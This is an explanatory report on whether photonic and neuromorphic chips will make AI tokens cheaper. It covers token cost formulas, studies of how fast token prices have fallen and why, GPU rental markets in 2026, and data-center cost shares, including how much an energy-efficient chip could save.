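# Whether neuromorphic and photonic hardware will make AI tokens cheaper

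## What a token costs and what the new chips are

A token is the unit of text that an AI language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Companies that run these models usually charge per million tokens, so that price has become the common measure of what AI costs. Graphics processing units (GPUs), electronic chips that perform a very large number of multiplications at once, produce most of these tokens. Two less familiar kinds of hardware might one day do some of this work. Photonic hardware uses light to do the arithmetic or to carry data between chips. Neuromorphic hardware copies some features of the brain by keeping memory next to the computing units and doing little until a signal arrives.

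People who expect AI to keep getting cheaper sometimes cite neuromorphic and photonic chips as a reason. This combines three claims: that token prices are falling, that new kinds of chip can lower the cost of a token, and that those chips will cause future price falls. Prices can fall without new hardware, because sellers cut their margins or smaller models improve. A photonic chip could beat a GPU on cost and still have no effect on the market if it arrived late or in small numbers. If such chips did sell widely, they would compete with the GPUs of that year, which will be better than today's.

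McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* covers 13 technologies that could make running AI models cheaper and rates four of them highest. One of the four uses light, but only to move data between chips. The report lists computing with light and neuromorphic chips separately, among approaches that might become an option in 2030 or later. On that schedule, neither would lower token prices in the next few years.

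### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose someone pastes a 600-word letter into a chatbot and asks for a 150-word summary. The input is about 800 tokens and the output about 200. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers, and from then on the model handles only numbers.

Training is building a model by repeatedly adjusting it on a huge body of text. Inference is using the finished model to answer a request. A developer trains a model once or occasionally but pays for inference on every request, and a popular model can receive billions of requests a day.

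A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion of them, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The model applies its weights by matrix multiplication. For example, if the inputs are 2, 0 and 1 and a row of weights is 0.5, 4 and 3, the model multiplies them in pairs and adds the results: 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 4. That is one number of the output. The next row of weights gives the next number, and the finished list goes on to the next layer of the model, which does the same with its own weights. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is this multiplying and adding, repeated billions of times for every token.

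Inference has two phases that put very different loads on a chip. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each block of weights from memory and uses it on all 800 tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The model also stores a record of each token in the key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to process the letter again later.

In decode, the next stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it runs through its layers again, rereads the KV cache, and adds the new token to it. A 200-token summary takes about 200 passes, and the weights have to reach the arithmetic units on each one. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) estimates that decode needs only about two operations for each byte of weights fetched. A chip in decode therefore spends much of its time waiting for memory, which limits the benefit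 of any invention that speeds up only the arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by batching, which means serving many users together so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them.

### Cost, price and fixed-capability price

"What a token costs" can mean three things. The cost per token is what the operator spends on hardware, buildings, power and staff to produce it. The price per token is what the customer pays, which is the cost plus the seller's margin or minus the seller's loss. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of any model that reaches a given score on a benchmark.

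The cost of producing tokens, the price a company charges for them, and the fixed-capability price can move separately. Suppose a company's model scores 80% on some test. In January the company spends $1.00 to produce a million tokens and charges $1.50, and nobody sells an equally good model for less. By December higher GPU rents have raised its cost to $1.20, but a rival has forced it to cut its price to $1.10. A third company has also released a much smaller model that scores 80% and charges $0.30 per million tokens. Over the year, without any new chip, the first company's cost rose by 20%, its price fell by 27%, and the fixed-capability price fell by 80%.

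Token prices and GPU rental rates moved in opposite directions during 2026, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to records from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramp's chief economist attributed the fall to price cuts by AI companies and to customers switching to simpler models. The average drops when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price.

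The price per token can also rise while a given capability gets cheaper, because a better model may need fewer tokens to do the job. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The token count fell almost ninefold but the bill fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. For models that reason at length, the bill for the whole task is therefore a better guide than the price of a million tokens. However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of frontier performance kept rising even as any fixed level of performance became much cheaper.

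A new chip acts directly on only one of these numbers, the cost per token.

### The formula

The cost of a million tokens follows from what the system costs per hour and how many tokens it turns out in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the system ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the same formula for use with the firm's public benchmark of AI chips. For example, a system that costs $3 an hour and produces 500 tokens a second makes 1.8 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $1.67.

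Three dollars is a realistic figure for one GPU. In mid-October 2026 the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022 that is still in wide use, rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of completed deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Owning one comes to much the same. Yuan and Long take a machine with eight H100s at $350,000, spread the purchase over two years of continuous use, add electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and arrive at $21 an hour, or about $2.60 per GPU. (They leave out the building and the staff.)

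The "tokens per second" in the formula is the system's total output across all users, not the speed at which one user receives text. A bigger batch makes tokens cheaper but slows each user's answer. Erdil (2025) worked out this trade-off in theory in *Inference economics of language models*, and Yuan and Long give figures for it. Their eight-GPU machine can run DeepSeek-R1, a large open Chinese model, for sixteen people at 17 tokens a second each, at about $21 per million tokens. With a hundred people, the cost drops to $9.41, but each person gets 6 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. A cost per token therefore means little without the speed each user gets, whether the hardware is a GPU or a possible replacement.

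Three things lower the result: a cheaper system, more tokens per second, and fewer hours idle.

A cheaper system is the simplest case. Halve the $3 and, at the same speed, the tokens cost 83 cents per million.

A chip that costs more per hour can produce much cheaper tokens if it is fast enough. NVIDIA puts its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at 90 tokens a second per GPU and $4.20 per million tokens, and the later Blackwell generation at 6,000 tokens a second and $0.12. These figures imply a cost of about $1.36 per GPU-hour for Hopper and $2.59 for Blackwell, so the newer system costs nearly twice as much to run but its tokens are 35 times cheaper. Vendors choose flattering comparisons, and the gap would be narrower under other conditions. Still, a chip's purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of its tokens.

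Idle hours raise the cost of a token, though they don't appear on a chip's specification sheet. An operator pays for a GPU whether or not anyone is using it. Tokens also can't be made at night and sold in the morning, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for model access, counts among the features that set them apart from other digital goods. *Token Economics Across Traffic Profiles on Dedicated GPUs* (Baranwal, 2026) describes a newer GPU, the H200, that rents for $3.44 an hour and produces 2,036 tokens a second at full load. A million tokens then cost 47 cents, or $4.69 at a tenth of that output.

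Measured costs vary even more widely. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran the open model Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s and varied only the traffic. Tokens cost $15.25 per million at one request a second and $0.87 per million at 25. Yuan and Long report a still larger gap for DeepSeek-R1, between their $21 and the $0.26 of a 96-GPU cluster that thousands of users keep busy. They are arguing for a rival chip aimed at small operators, so the high figure helps their case, but Patil also found that tokens cost much more when traffic is low.

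*The tokenomics of self-hosted LLMs* (Royer, 2026) names only two ways to lower the cost of a token, spending less and serving more, and counts idle time as a failure to serve. A better chip does not bring in more customers, so a photonic or neuromorphic system that sat idle most of the day would lose much of its advantage. A specialised machine may well be harder to keep busy than a GPU, which can run almost anything.

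### The GPU and its possible successors

Any new chip has to beat the GPU, a strong incumbent. NVIDIA's H100 GPU performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, holds 80 gigabytes in its fast memory, reads that memory at 3.35 terabytes a second and draws up to 700 watts. GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI chips. Patel and Singh attribute this as much to software as to hardware, because programmers have spent years building tools on NVIDIA's CUDA platform and leaving it is expensive. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium compete with the GPU, but they are also digital electronic chips that fetch weights from memory and multiply, so they count as conventional hardware.

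A photonic processor uses light to do matrix multiplication. It encodes the input numbers in light beams and sends them through tiny optical components whose settings represent the weights. The multiplication and addition happen as the light passes through, and detectors measure the result. The chip reads numbers from electronic memory and writes results back to it, so it also needs converters, which turn digital values into analog signals and back.

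An optical link carries data between chips as light, while ordinary electronic chips still do the computing. Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, mostly over copper wire at short range. Co-packaged optics, the version that attracts the most attention, puts the parts that convert between electricity and light in the same package as the chip. Today those parts usually sit in a separate plug-in module.

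A neuromorphic chip stores the weights beside the units that use them, so they do not have to be fetched from a separate memory, and it computes mainly when a signal arrives. In the small multiplication above, such a chip could skip 0 × 4, which a GPU would normally compute like any other product. Many neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send each other brief pulses and otherwise stay silent. Others, such as IBM's NorthPole, also keep memory close to the computing units but do not depend on spikes.

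## How fast token prices have fallen and why

Researchers agree that token prices have fallen a lot, but their estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. If prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $1 today will cost 10 cents in a year and one cent in two years. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers measured different things.

### The main measurements

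*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the widest range of estimates. For each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI chose a score that a well-known model had reached, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched the score at a lower price than any before it. It calculated the yearly fall from the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of those prices. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, weighted three to one toward input.

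GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens on this measure in March 2023. In May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4's science score for 13 cents, and that December Microsoft's Phi 4 easily beat the same score for 12 cents. Epoch's fitted line drops 40-fold a year. Calculating the rate from only the first and last prices gives about 26-fold a year, so the estimate depends on the method even with the same data.

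Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest fall was for models matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test, from $3.25 to 12 cents in 18 months. The fastest was for models matching GPT-4o on a science test, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. That yearly rate is extrapolated from only four models over seven months, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. Epoch's researchers doubted that the fastest trends, all of which began after January 2024, would last.

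In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of comparing prices per token. They collected the comparison site Artificial Analysis's price lists for April 2024 to October 2025 from the Internet Archive, and multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model used on each benchmark. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models, far more per benchmark than Epoch had.

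Among models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. That estimate uses 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. The MIT researchers summarize the decline as five- to tenfold a year.

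The total cost of running the newest models did not fall. In the MIT data, the average cost of a run across all models stayed roughly constant on SWE-bench Verified and rose on GPQA Diamond. For some models, a single SWE-bench run cost thousands of dollars. Newer models are larger and reason at greater length, which offset the savings.

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. In its FrontierMath example, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. In a footnote, Epoch called its own earlier price study less than ideal evidence because it left out reasoning models and was probably more exposed than most to models tuned for benchmarks.

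*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, reports much slower declines. It sorts models into three groups by input price: economy (under 50 cents per million tokens), mid-tier, and flagship (over $5). Economy prices halved every 1.1 years, a 1.9-fold fall per year, and mid-tier prices halved every 1.55 years, a 1.6-fold fall per year. Flagship prices followed no clear trend. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

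Grouping models by price understates the fall. A model whose price drops from $6 to 40 cents moves from the flagship group to the economy group, so the flagship average never includes the cut. The groups are also a poor guide to capability, since an economy model of 2026 can do far more than one from 2023. The study's headline figure is a 600-fold decline, from GPT-3 at $60 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, and Gemini is a much better model than GPT-3.

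| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability | Very roughly 5- to 10-fold |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | List prices within a price band | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

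### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how fast prices have fallen depend most on the benchmark and score chosen. In the MIT data, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, and the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. The price of a score that only one expensive model reaches can fall a long way when competitors arrive, but it has little room to fall once dozens of cheap models reach the same score. Any average therefore depends on how many hard and easy targets the researcher included.

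The measured rate of decline also depends on the period studied. Epoch's study starts in 2021 and includes the first steep falls of a new market, while the MIT price lists begin in April 2024. A later start does not always give a lower rate, since excluding data from before January 2024 raises Epoch's median decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

Benchmark contamination inflates estimates of how fast prices have fallen. Developers sometimes train on benchmark questions by accident or design their training with the benchmark in mind, so a small model can match a large one on the test but not on real tasks. Epoch's researchers thought this had become more common since 2024. They also warned that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A price series based on the cheapest model above a given score will tend to include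 these models.

Most customers don't buy from the cheapest seller. The MIT figures above cover only models that were the best value at the time. With every model included, the yearly price decline shrinks from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on AIME. The MIT team also used the lowest price any provider charged for a model and excluded price increases, which mostly occurred when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. Both choices make sense for tracking the lowest prices available, but the average company doesn't follow prices that closely.

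The last difference is the number of tokens per task. Epoch left reasoning models out of its 2025 study because they write so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. Token counts also mattered in one case among non-reasoning models. At the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the price per token fell 400-fold a year, but the cost of the whole test fell 200-fold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, use more tokens than closed models on similar tasks, according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. Their price advantage is therefore smaller per answer than per token.

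The most defensible estimate is that token prices have fallen five- to tenfold a year for customers who keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, but customers who always buy the newest flagship may have seen no fall.

### What made tokens cheaper

The cost of running a model depends mainly on how many of its weights it uses to produce each token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, the same MIT team, explained in an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong that the arithmetic and the data moved from memory both grow in proportion to that number. They sorted improvements into those that reduce the number of weights needed for a given quality and those that reduce the cost per weight. Shorter answers and lower profit margins also reduce the bill, but they don't make tokens cheaper to produce.

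Token prices have fallen partly because better training lets a small model do what once took a large one. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and scored 44% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights scored 64% and cost 8 cents per million. Another method, mixture of experts, keeps the model large but uses only part of it for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time, which takes about one-eighteenth of the computation that using all of them would. The saving at equal quality is smaller, because a conventional model would need fewer than 671 billion weights to do as well.

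**Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate answers and reasoning written by a stronger one. Epoch's researchers give it as their main example of how small models catch up. None of these studies separates its effect from other improvements in training. Distillation probably has a limit, since a model below some size may be unable to do general work however good its teacher was.

**Lower-precision numbers.** Engineers can store each weight in fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy. For GLM-5, a large open-weight Chinese model, a GPU must read about 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits per weight and about 21 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026). Where memory speed is the bottleneck, halving the bits can nearly double the same machine's output. Operators can do this only a few times, because going much below 4 bits per weight damages the model.

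**Batching and other serving software.** Batching has the largest range of any factor. In one SemiAnalysis configuration, a GPU produced about 5,900 tokens a second when each user received 25, but only about 200 when each user received 260. Operators can choose between speed and cost at any time, so this trade-off does not itself explain why prices fell. Better software does, because it allows larger batches at the same speed or more speed at the same cost. One example is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Another is TileRT, which keeps the whole decode phase running on the GPU without stops between steps. At the same cost per output token, it gave users up to twice the speed of ordinary software. Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai already use it to sell fast versions of their models that run on GPUs rather than specialised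 chips.

**New GPU generations.** The MIT team assumed, based on earlier Epoch research, that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which makes it about 1.4 times cheaper each year. NVIDIA claims a much larger gain of 35-fold between its Hopper and Blackwell generations, but it compares the cost of tokens, so its number also includes the software and number formats that came with the new chips. Some of these gains depend on both hardware and software. Four-bit arithmetic, for example, gives its full benefit only on a chip with circuits designed for it, but a method that counts only cheaper arithmetic as hardware progress will attribute such gains to software.

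Developers have trained models to use fewer tokens per task by reasoning more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. This accounted for all of the saving in the FrontierMath example.

**Competition** is the hardest cause to measure because sellers do not publish their margins. The MIT team therefore looked at open-weight models separately. Any company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so the price should stay close to the cost of production. The developer of a closed model has no direct competitor selling the same model. If closed models become cheaper faster than open ones, the extra fall may come from shrinking margins.

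The table below splits the fall in token prices into three factors that multiply together. The first is the fall for all models divided by the fall for open-weight models alone, the second is the 30% yearly fall in hardware cost, and the third is what remains.

| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Faster fall among all models than among open ones, perhaps competition | 1.2 × | 2.5 × |
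| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 × | 1.4 × |
| Smaller models and better software | 3.2 × | 3.3 × |
| Total | 5.3 × | 11.7 × |

By this estimate, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and a seventh on AIME, measured on a logarithmic scale. Smaller models and better software, which the MIT team calls algorithmic progress, give about a threefold improvement a year on both tests. The agreement is reassuring, but the confidence interval for the GPQA figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The threefold figure also depends on counting only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the GPQA estimate after the hardware adjustment is 0.85, which would mean no progress.

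The team's LessWrong analysis used a different method and reached a similar answer. It compared models of different ages at their mid-2025 prices, when every provider was running them on current hardware, so it left out most of the effect of better chips. Open-weight models became 3 to 12 times cheaper a year, depending on the method, and input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that most of the 100- to 1,000-fold falls elsewhere in the market came from competition and other non-technical causes, and that such falls end once prices reach the competitive level. Technical progress can keep lowering prices for longer.

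Epoch's researchers, by contrast, found no clear evidence that falling margins explained their results, though they did not model the causes. One weakness of the MIT argument is that closed models may have become cheaper faster because the leading companies had better engineers or better small models, rather than because they gave up profit. Open-weight prices are also an imperfect guide to cost, since a provider may charge extra for speed, as one reader of the LessWrong post pointed out, or sell below cost to win customers.

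Evidence in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* points toward competition as a cause. A statistical test places a break in the price series at May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. The paper attributes −0.9% of the total price decline to GPU hardware and about 104% to a residual that its production model does not explain. Its conclusion that software innovation drove the fall goes too far, because the residual also includes any cut in profit margins. The −0.9% is not a precise estimate, since it is based on only 62 prices, 16 of them from before the break, but it agrees with the MIT result that hardware played the smaller part.

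### Whether any of the fall came from photonic or neuromorphic chips

None of these studies attributes any of the fall to photonic or neuromorphic computing. The hardware they cover is conventional accelerators, mostly GPUs. The largest measured effects came from smaller models and better serving software, which run on chips that operators already own.

The most similar machines on the market are those of Cerebras and Groq, which hold weights in on-chip memory. The MIT price data includes Cerebras as a seller. But both companies make digital electronic chips, and their strength is speed for individual users. SemiAnalysis places them in the premium part of the market, where customers pay more for fast answers, so they are unlikely to offer the lowest prices.

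Optical links are more likely to have contributed a small share of the fall in token prices, because data centers already use optical fiber to connect machines. Nobody has measured that share. If it exists, it is part of the gains from larger GPU systems. The AI boom raised the price of fiber, among other goods, in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

Photonic and neuromorphic chips have not been deployed at scale, so they could not have affected past token prices. The price history therefore offers no direct evidence for or against them. A forecaster who extends the past trend and attributes it to these chips would be counting gains that came from other sources.

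### Prices in 2026

By 2026, list prices varied enormously between models on sale at the same time. The *Tiered* study recorded the prices of the 318 models offered on the marketplace OpenRouter on March 28. The median model cost $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. A few very expensive models raised the means to $3.42 and $11.85. OpenAI's o1-pro cost $150 per million input tokens, 15,000 times as much as the cheapest model.

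Because prices vary so widely, the average depends more on which models people use than on any one price. Silicon Data, a market-data company, publishes an index of the average price customers pay per million tokens across more than 400 models, weighted by spending (Salas, *LLM Token Expenditure Index*). The index fell 53%, from a peak near $2.07 in May 2026 to 97 cents on August 31, according to Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May*, whose headline rounds the figure up. The article attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models. In June, analysts at Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had attributed the decline to a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy companies can afford, and the everyday AI that everyone else uses, Fortune (2026) reported.

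Another index, The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026), gives a very different level. It stood at $5.11 per million tokens on October 22, up 8.9% in a week. It covers the 23 models that attract about 95% of the spending on OpenRouter's 50 largest, and weights their list prices by how much customers spend on each. If customers buy 90 million tokens at 50 cents per million and 10 million at $10, they spend $145, or $1.45 per million. Weighting the two prices by spending instead gives $7.05, because most of the money goes to the expensive model. The Grid's own page reports spending of $32.0 million a day on 28.1 trillion tokens, which comes to $1.14 per million, less than a quarter of the index.

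The $5.11 is therefore a better guide to the list prices of the models people spend the most on, and the $1.14 is a better guide to the price of a typical token. Buyers can also pay less than the list price, because large customers negotiate and providers discount reused prompts that they have stored. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) reports that headline rates often give an incomplete picture of pricing, and that businesses and independent developers behave differently.

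The average token price can fall quickly with little help from new technology. In the most recent monthly figures, from October to November 2026, paid token use rose 79% while the average price, weighted by the number of tokens, fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose only 8%. No chip or algorithm cuts costs by 39% across a whole market in a month, so the drop must have come mainly from price cuts and from customers moving to cheaper models.

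### Why GPU rents rose while tokens got cheaper

In the same year, the hardware that produces tokens became more expensive to rent. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month and checks their answers against real transactions. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed deals stood at $2.74. The two series cover different kinds of contract, so comparing them gives only an approximate figure for the rise since March.

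Customers wanted both H100s and Blackwell chips, although most observers had expected H100 rental prices to fall once Blackwell arrived with a much lower cost of computing. SemiAnalysis attributes the demand to image and video generation, open-weight models, and above all software agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a chat does. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before.

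Supply tightened at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory chip were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their parts costs had risen, and some operators then delayed or canceled new data centers. In the spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

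Tokens can get cheaper while chip rents rise if each chip's output grows faster than its rent. Suppose a company rents an H100 at $1.70 an hour and runs a model that produces 500 tokens a second. A million tokens cost 94 cents. A year later the rent is $2.74, but a smaller model with the same benchmark score produces 2,000 tokens a second on the same chip, so a million tokens cost 38 cents. The cost of that level of capability fell 60% while rent rose 61%. The MIT team estimated that smaller models and better software bring a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, rents would have to triple in a year to cancel the gain.

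Cheaper tokens can even push GPU rents up, because people run more useful tasks when each one costs less, and that increases demand for the machines. SemiAnalysis argues that users of AI tools get back five to ten times what they pay, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. The firm helps to arrange GPU rentals, and its estimate reflects the experience of enthusiastic early users. Still, it explains how an old chip can keep its rent. Better software gets more work out of each hour on the chip, and as long as computing is scarce, the owner can charge for some of the improvement.

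This also changes how much of the fall in cost in 2026 can be credited to hardware rather than to models and software. The MIT calculation assumes that hardware gets 30% cheaper every year. For an operator who rented the same H100 throughout the year, hardware became more expensive, so all of the fall in cost had to come from models and software. An operator who could get Blackwell chips may still have gained by switching to them.

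The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers see some AI startups quietly trying to pass on computing capacity they no longer need. At the end of November, Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, described SpaceX cutting the rent on its Blackwell chips by nearly 30% and Anthropic handing back chips. He expected new American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips to free up more in the short term. These are only a few deals, however, and EconoTimes still recorded rising GPU rents in November. If rents do fall, conventional chips will produce cheaper tokens with no new technology, and photonic and neuromorphic machines will have a lower cost to beat.

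## What a data center spends on a token

Developers of photonic and neuromorphic chips mostly promise to save energy. How much that could lower the cost of a token depends on energy's share of the cost, which is about 7% for a large American data center full of current GPUs.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical data center that a big American technology company owns and runs itself. The computing equipment consists entirely of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and can draw one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. Epoch estimates the total cost of ownership at $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. According to Epoch's *The finances of AI*, that covers $0.9 billion a year of running costs and $38 billion of purchases spread over time.

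To add purchases to running costs, Epoch turns each purchase into a yearly charge, much as a mortgage turns the price of a house into payments. It multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor:

factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here n is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the yearly return that investors expect on their money. Suppose a rack costs $1 million and lasts five years. Spreading the price evenly gives $200,000 a year. If investors also expect a 6.5% return on the money still tied up in the rack, the yearly charge rises to about $240,000, or 0.24 times the price. Epoch uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

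Servers make up 60% of the yearly total. Epoch's totals imply that, of $38 billion in purchases, about $24 billion goes to servers and networking and $14 billion to the building and its grid connection. This split matches the $7.6 billion in yearly charges on those purchases, at 24 cents on the dollar for the first group and 13 cents for the second. An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, also put everything except computing equipment at $14 billion per gigawatt.

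The energy bill follows from four of Epoch's inputs. The equipment can draw 1 gigawatt. Cooling and electrical losses add 14%. The site uses 71% of its capacity on average, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

| Part of the cost | Billion dollars a year | Share |
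|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Networking | about 0.7 | 8% |
| Building, grid connection, land | about 1.8 | 21% |
| Energy | 0.59 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water | about 0.3 | 4% |
| Total | 8.5 | 100% |

Rounding in the published factors could move a few hundred million dollars between networking and the building, but it barely affects the energy line.

Other estimates also put energy well below hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the cost of building a data center at $4.5 million per NVL72 rack, against $190,000 a year to run it. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. He put NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems at $47 billion per gigawatt, with a power bill of $1.3 billion a year and depreciation six times as large.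 Energy is then 14% of the two combined, a higher share than in the other estimates. A site drawing a full gigawatt all year would have that power bill if electricity cost about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a higher electricity price and heavier use explain much of the difference.

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight Chinese model, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A rack costs about $2.6 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, so the roughly $21 billion spent on servers at Epoch's site would buy about 8,000 racks. Each rack's share of the site's yearly cost would be about $1.06 million. Working at full output 71% of the time, a rack would generate 9 trillion tokens a year at about 12 cents per million, including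 less than one cent for electricity. Tokens would cost more at a site with more idle hours.

### What an efficient chip would save

If a new chip used a tenth of the electricity per token but cost the same to buy per token, the energy bill would fall by $0.53 billion and the total cost by 6%. Free electricity would save only 7%. Conventional computing gets 6% cheaper in about two months at the MIT team's assumed rate of 30% a year.

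Six percent is also generous, because it assumes that every machine in the building becomes ten times more efficient. GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other processors, networking, storage, cooling and electrical losses. A chip that replaced only the GPUs, and used a tenth of their energy, would cut the bill by 36% and the cost of a token by about 2.5%. (Cooling would shrink a little too.)

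A data center that draws less power needs a smaller building and grid connection, with fewer transformers, backup generators and cooling units. Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of a data center's purchase cost, according to an analysis by the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. A third of Epoch's $38 billion is $12.7 billion, or about $1.65 billion a year. If cutting energy use by nine-tenths also cut this cost by nine-tenths, the total saving would be $2 billion a year, or 24%. If only the GPUs became more efficient, the saving would be about 9%.

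This saving doesn't appear on the electricity bill, and it applies only to new buildings. An operator who has already paid for a gigawatt of transformers gets no money back by leaving them idle, and would do better to use the spare capacity for more chips.

If cheaper chips also halved the cost of servers per token, the yearly cost would fall by another $2.55 billion to $3.9 billion, less than half of today's.

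| Change, for the same number of tokens | Billion dollars a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Today's GPUs | 8.5 | |
| A tenth of the energy | 8.0 | 6% |
| A tenth of the energy, smaller building | 6.5 | 24% |
| A tenth of the energy, smaller building, servers at half price | 3.9 | 54% |
| Servers at half price, nothing else | 5.95 | 30% |

Halving the price of the servers lowers the cost of a token more than cutting energy use tenfold and shrinking the building to match. If servers built with a chip that used a tenth of the energy cost 10% more per token than GPU servers, the extra cost would cancel the whole electricity saving. Counting the saving from the smaller building too, they could cost about 39% more per token before the chip lost its advantage.

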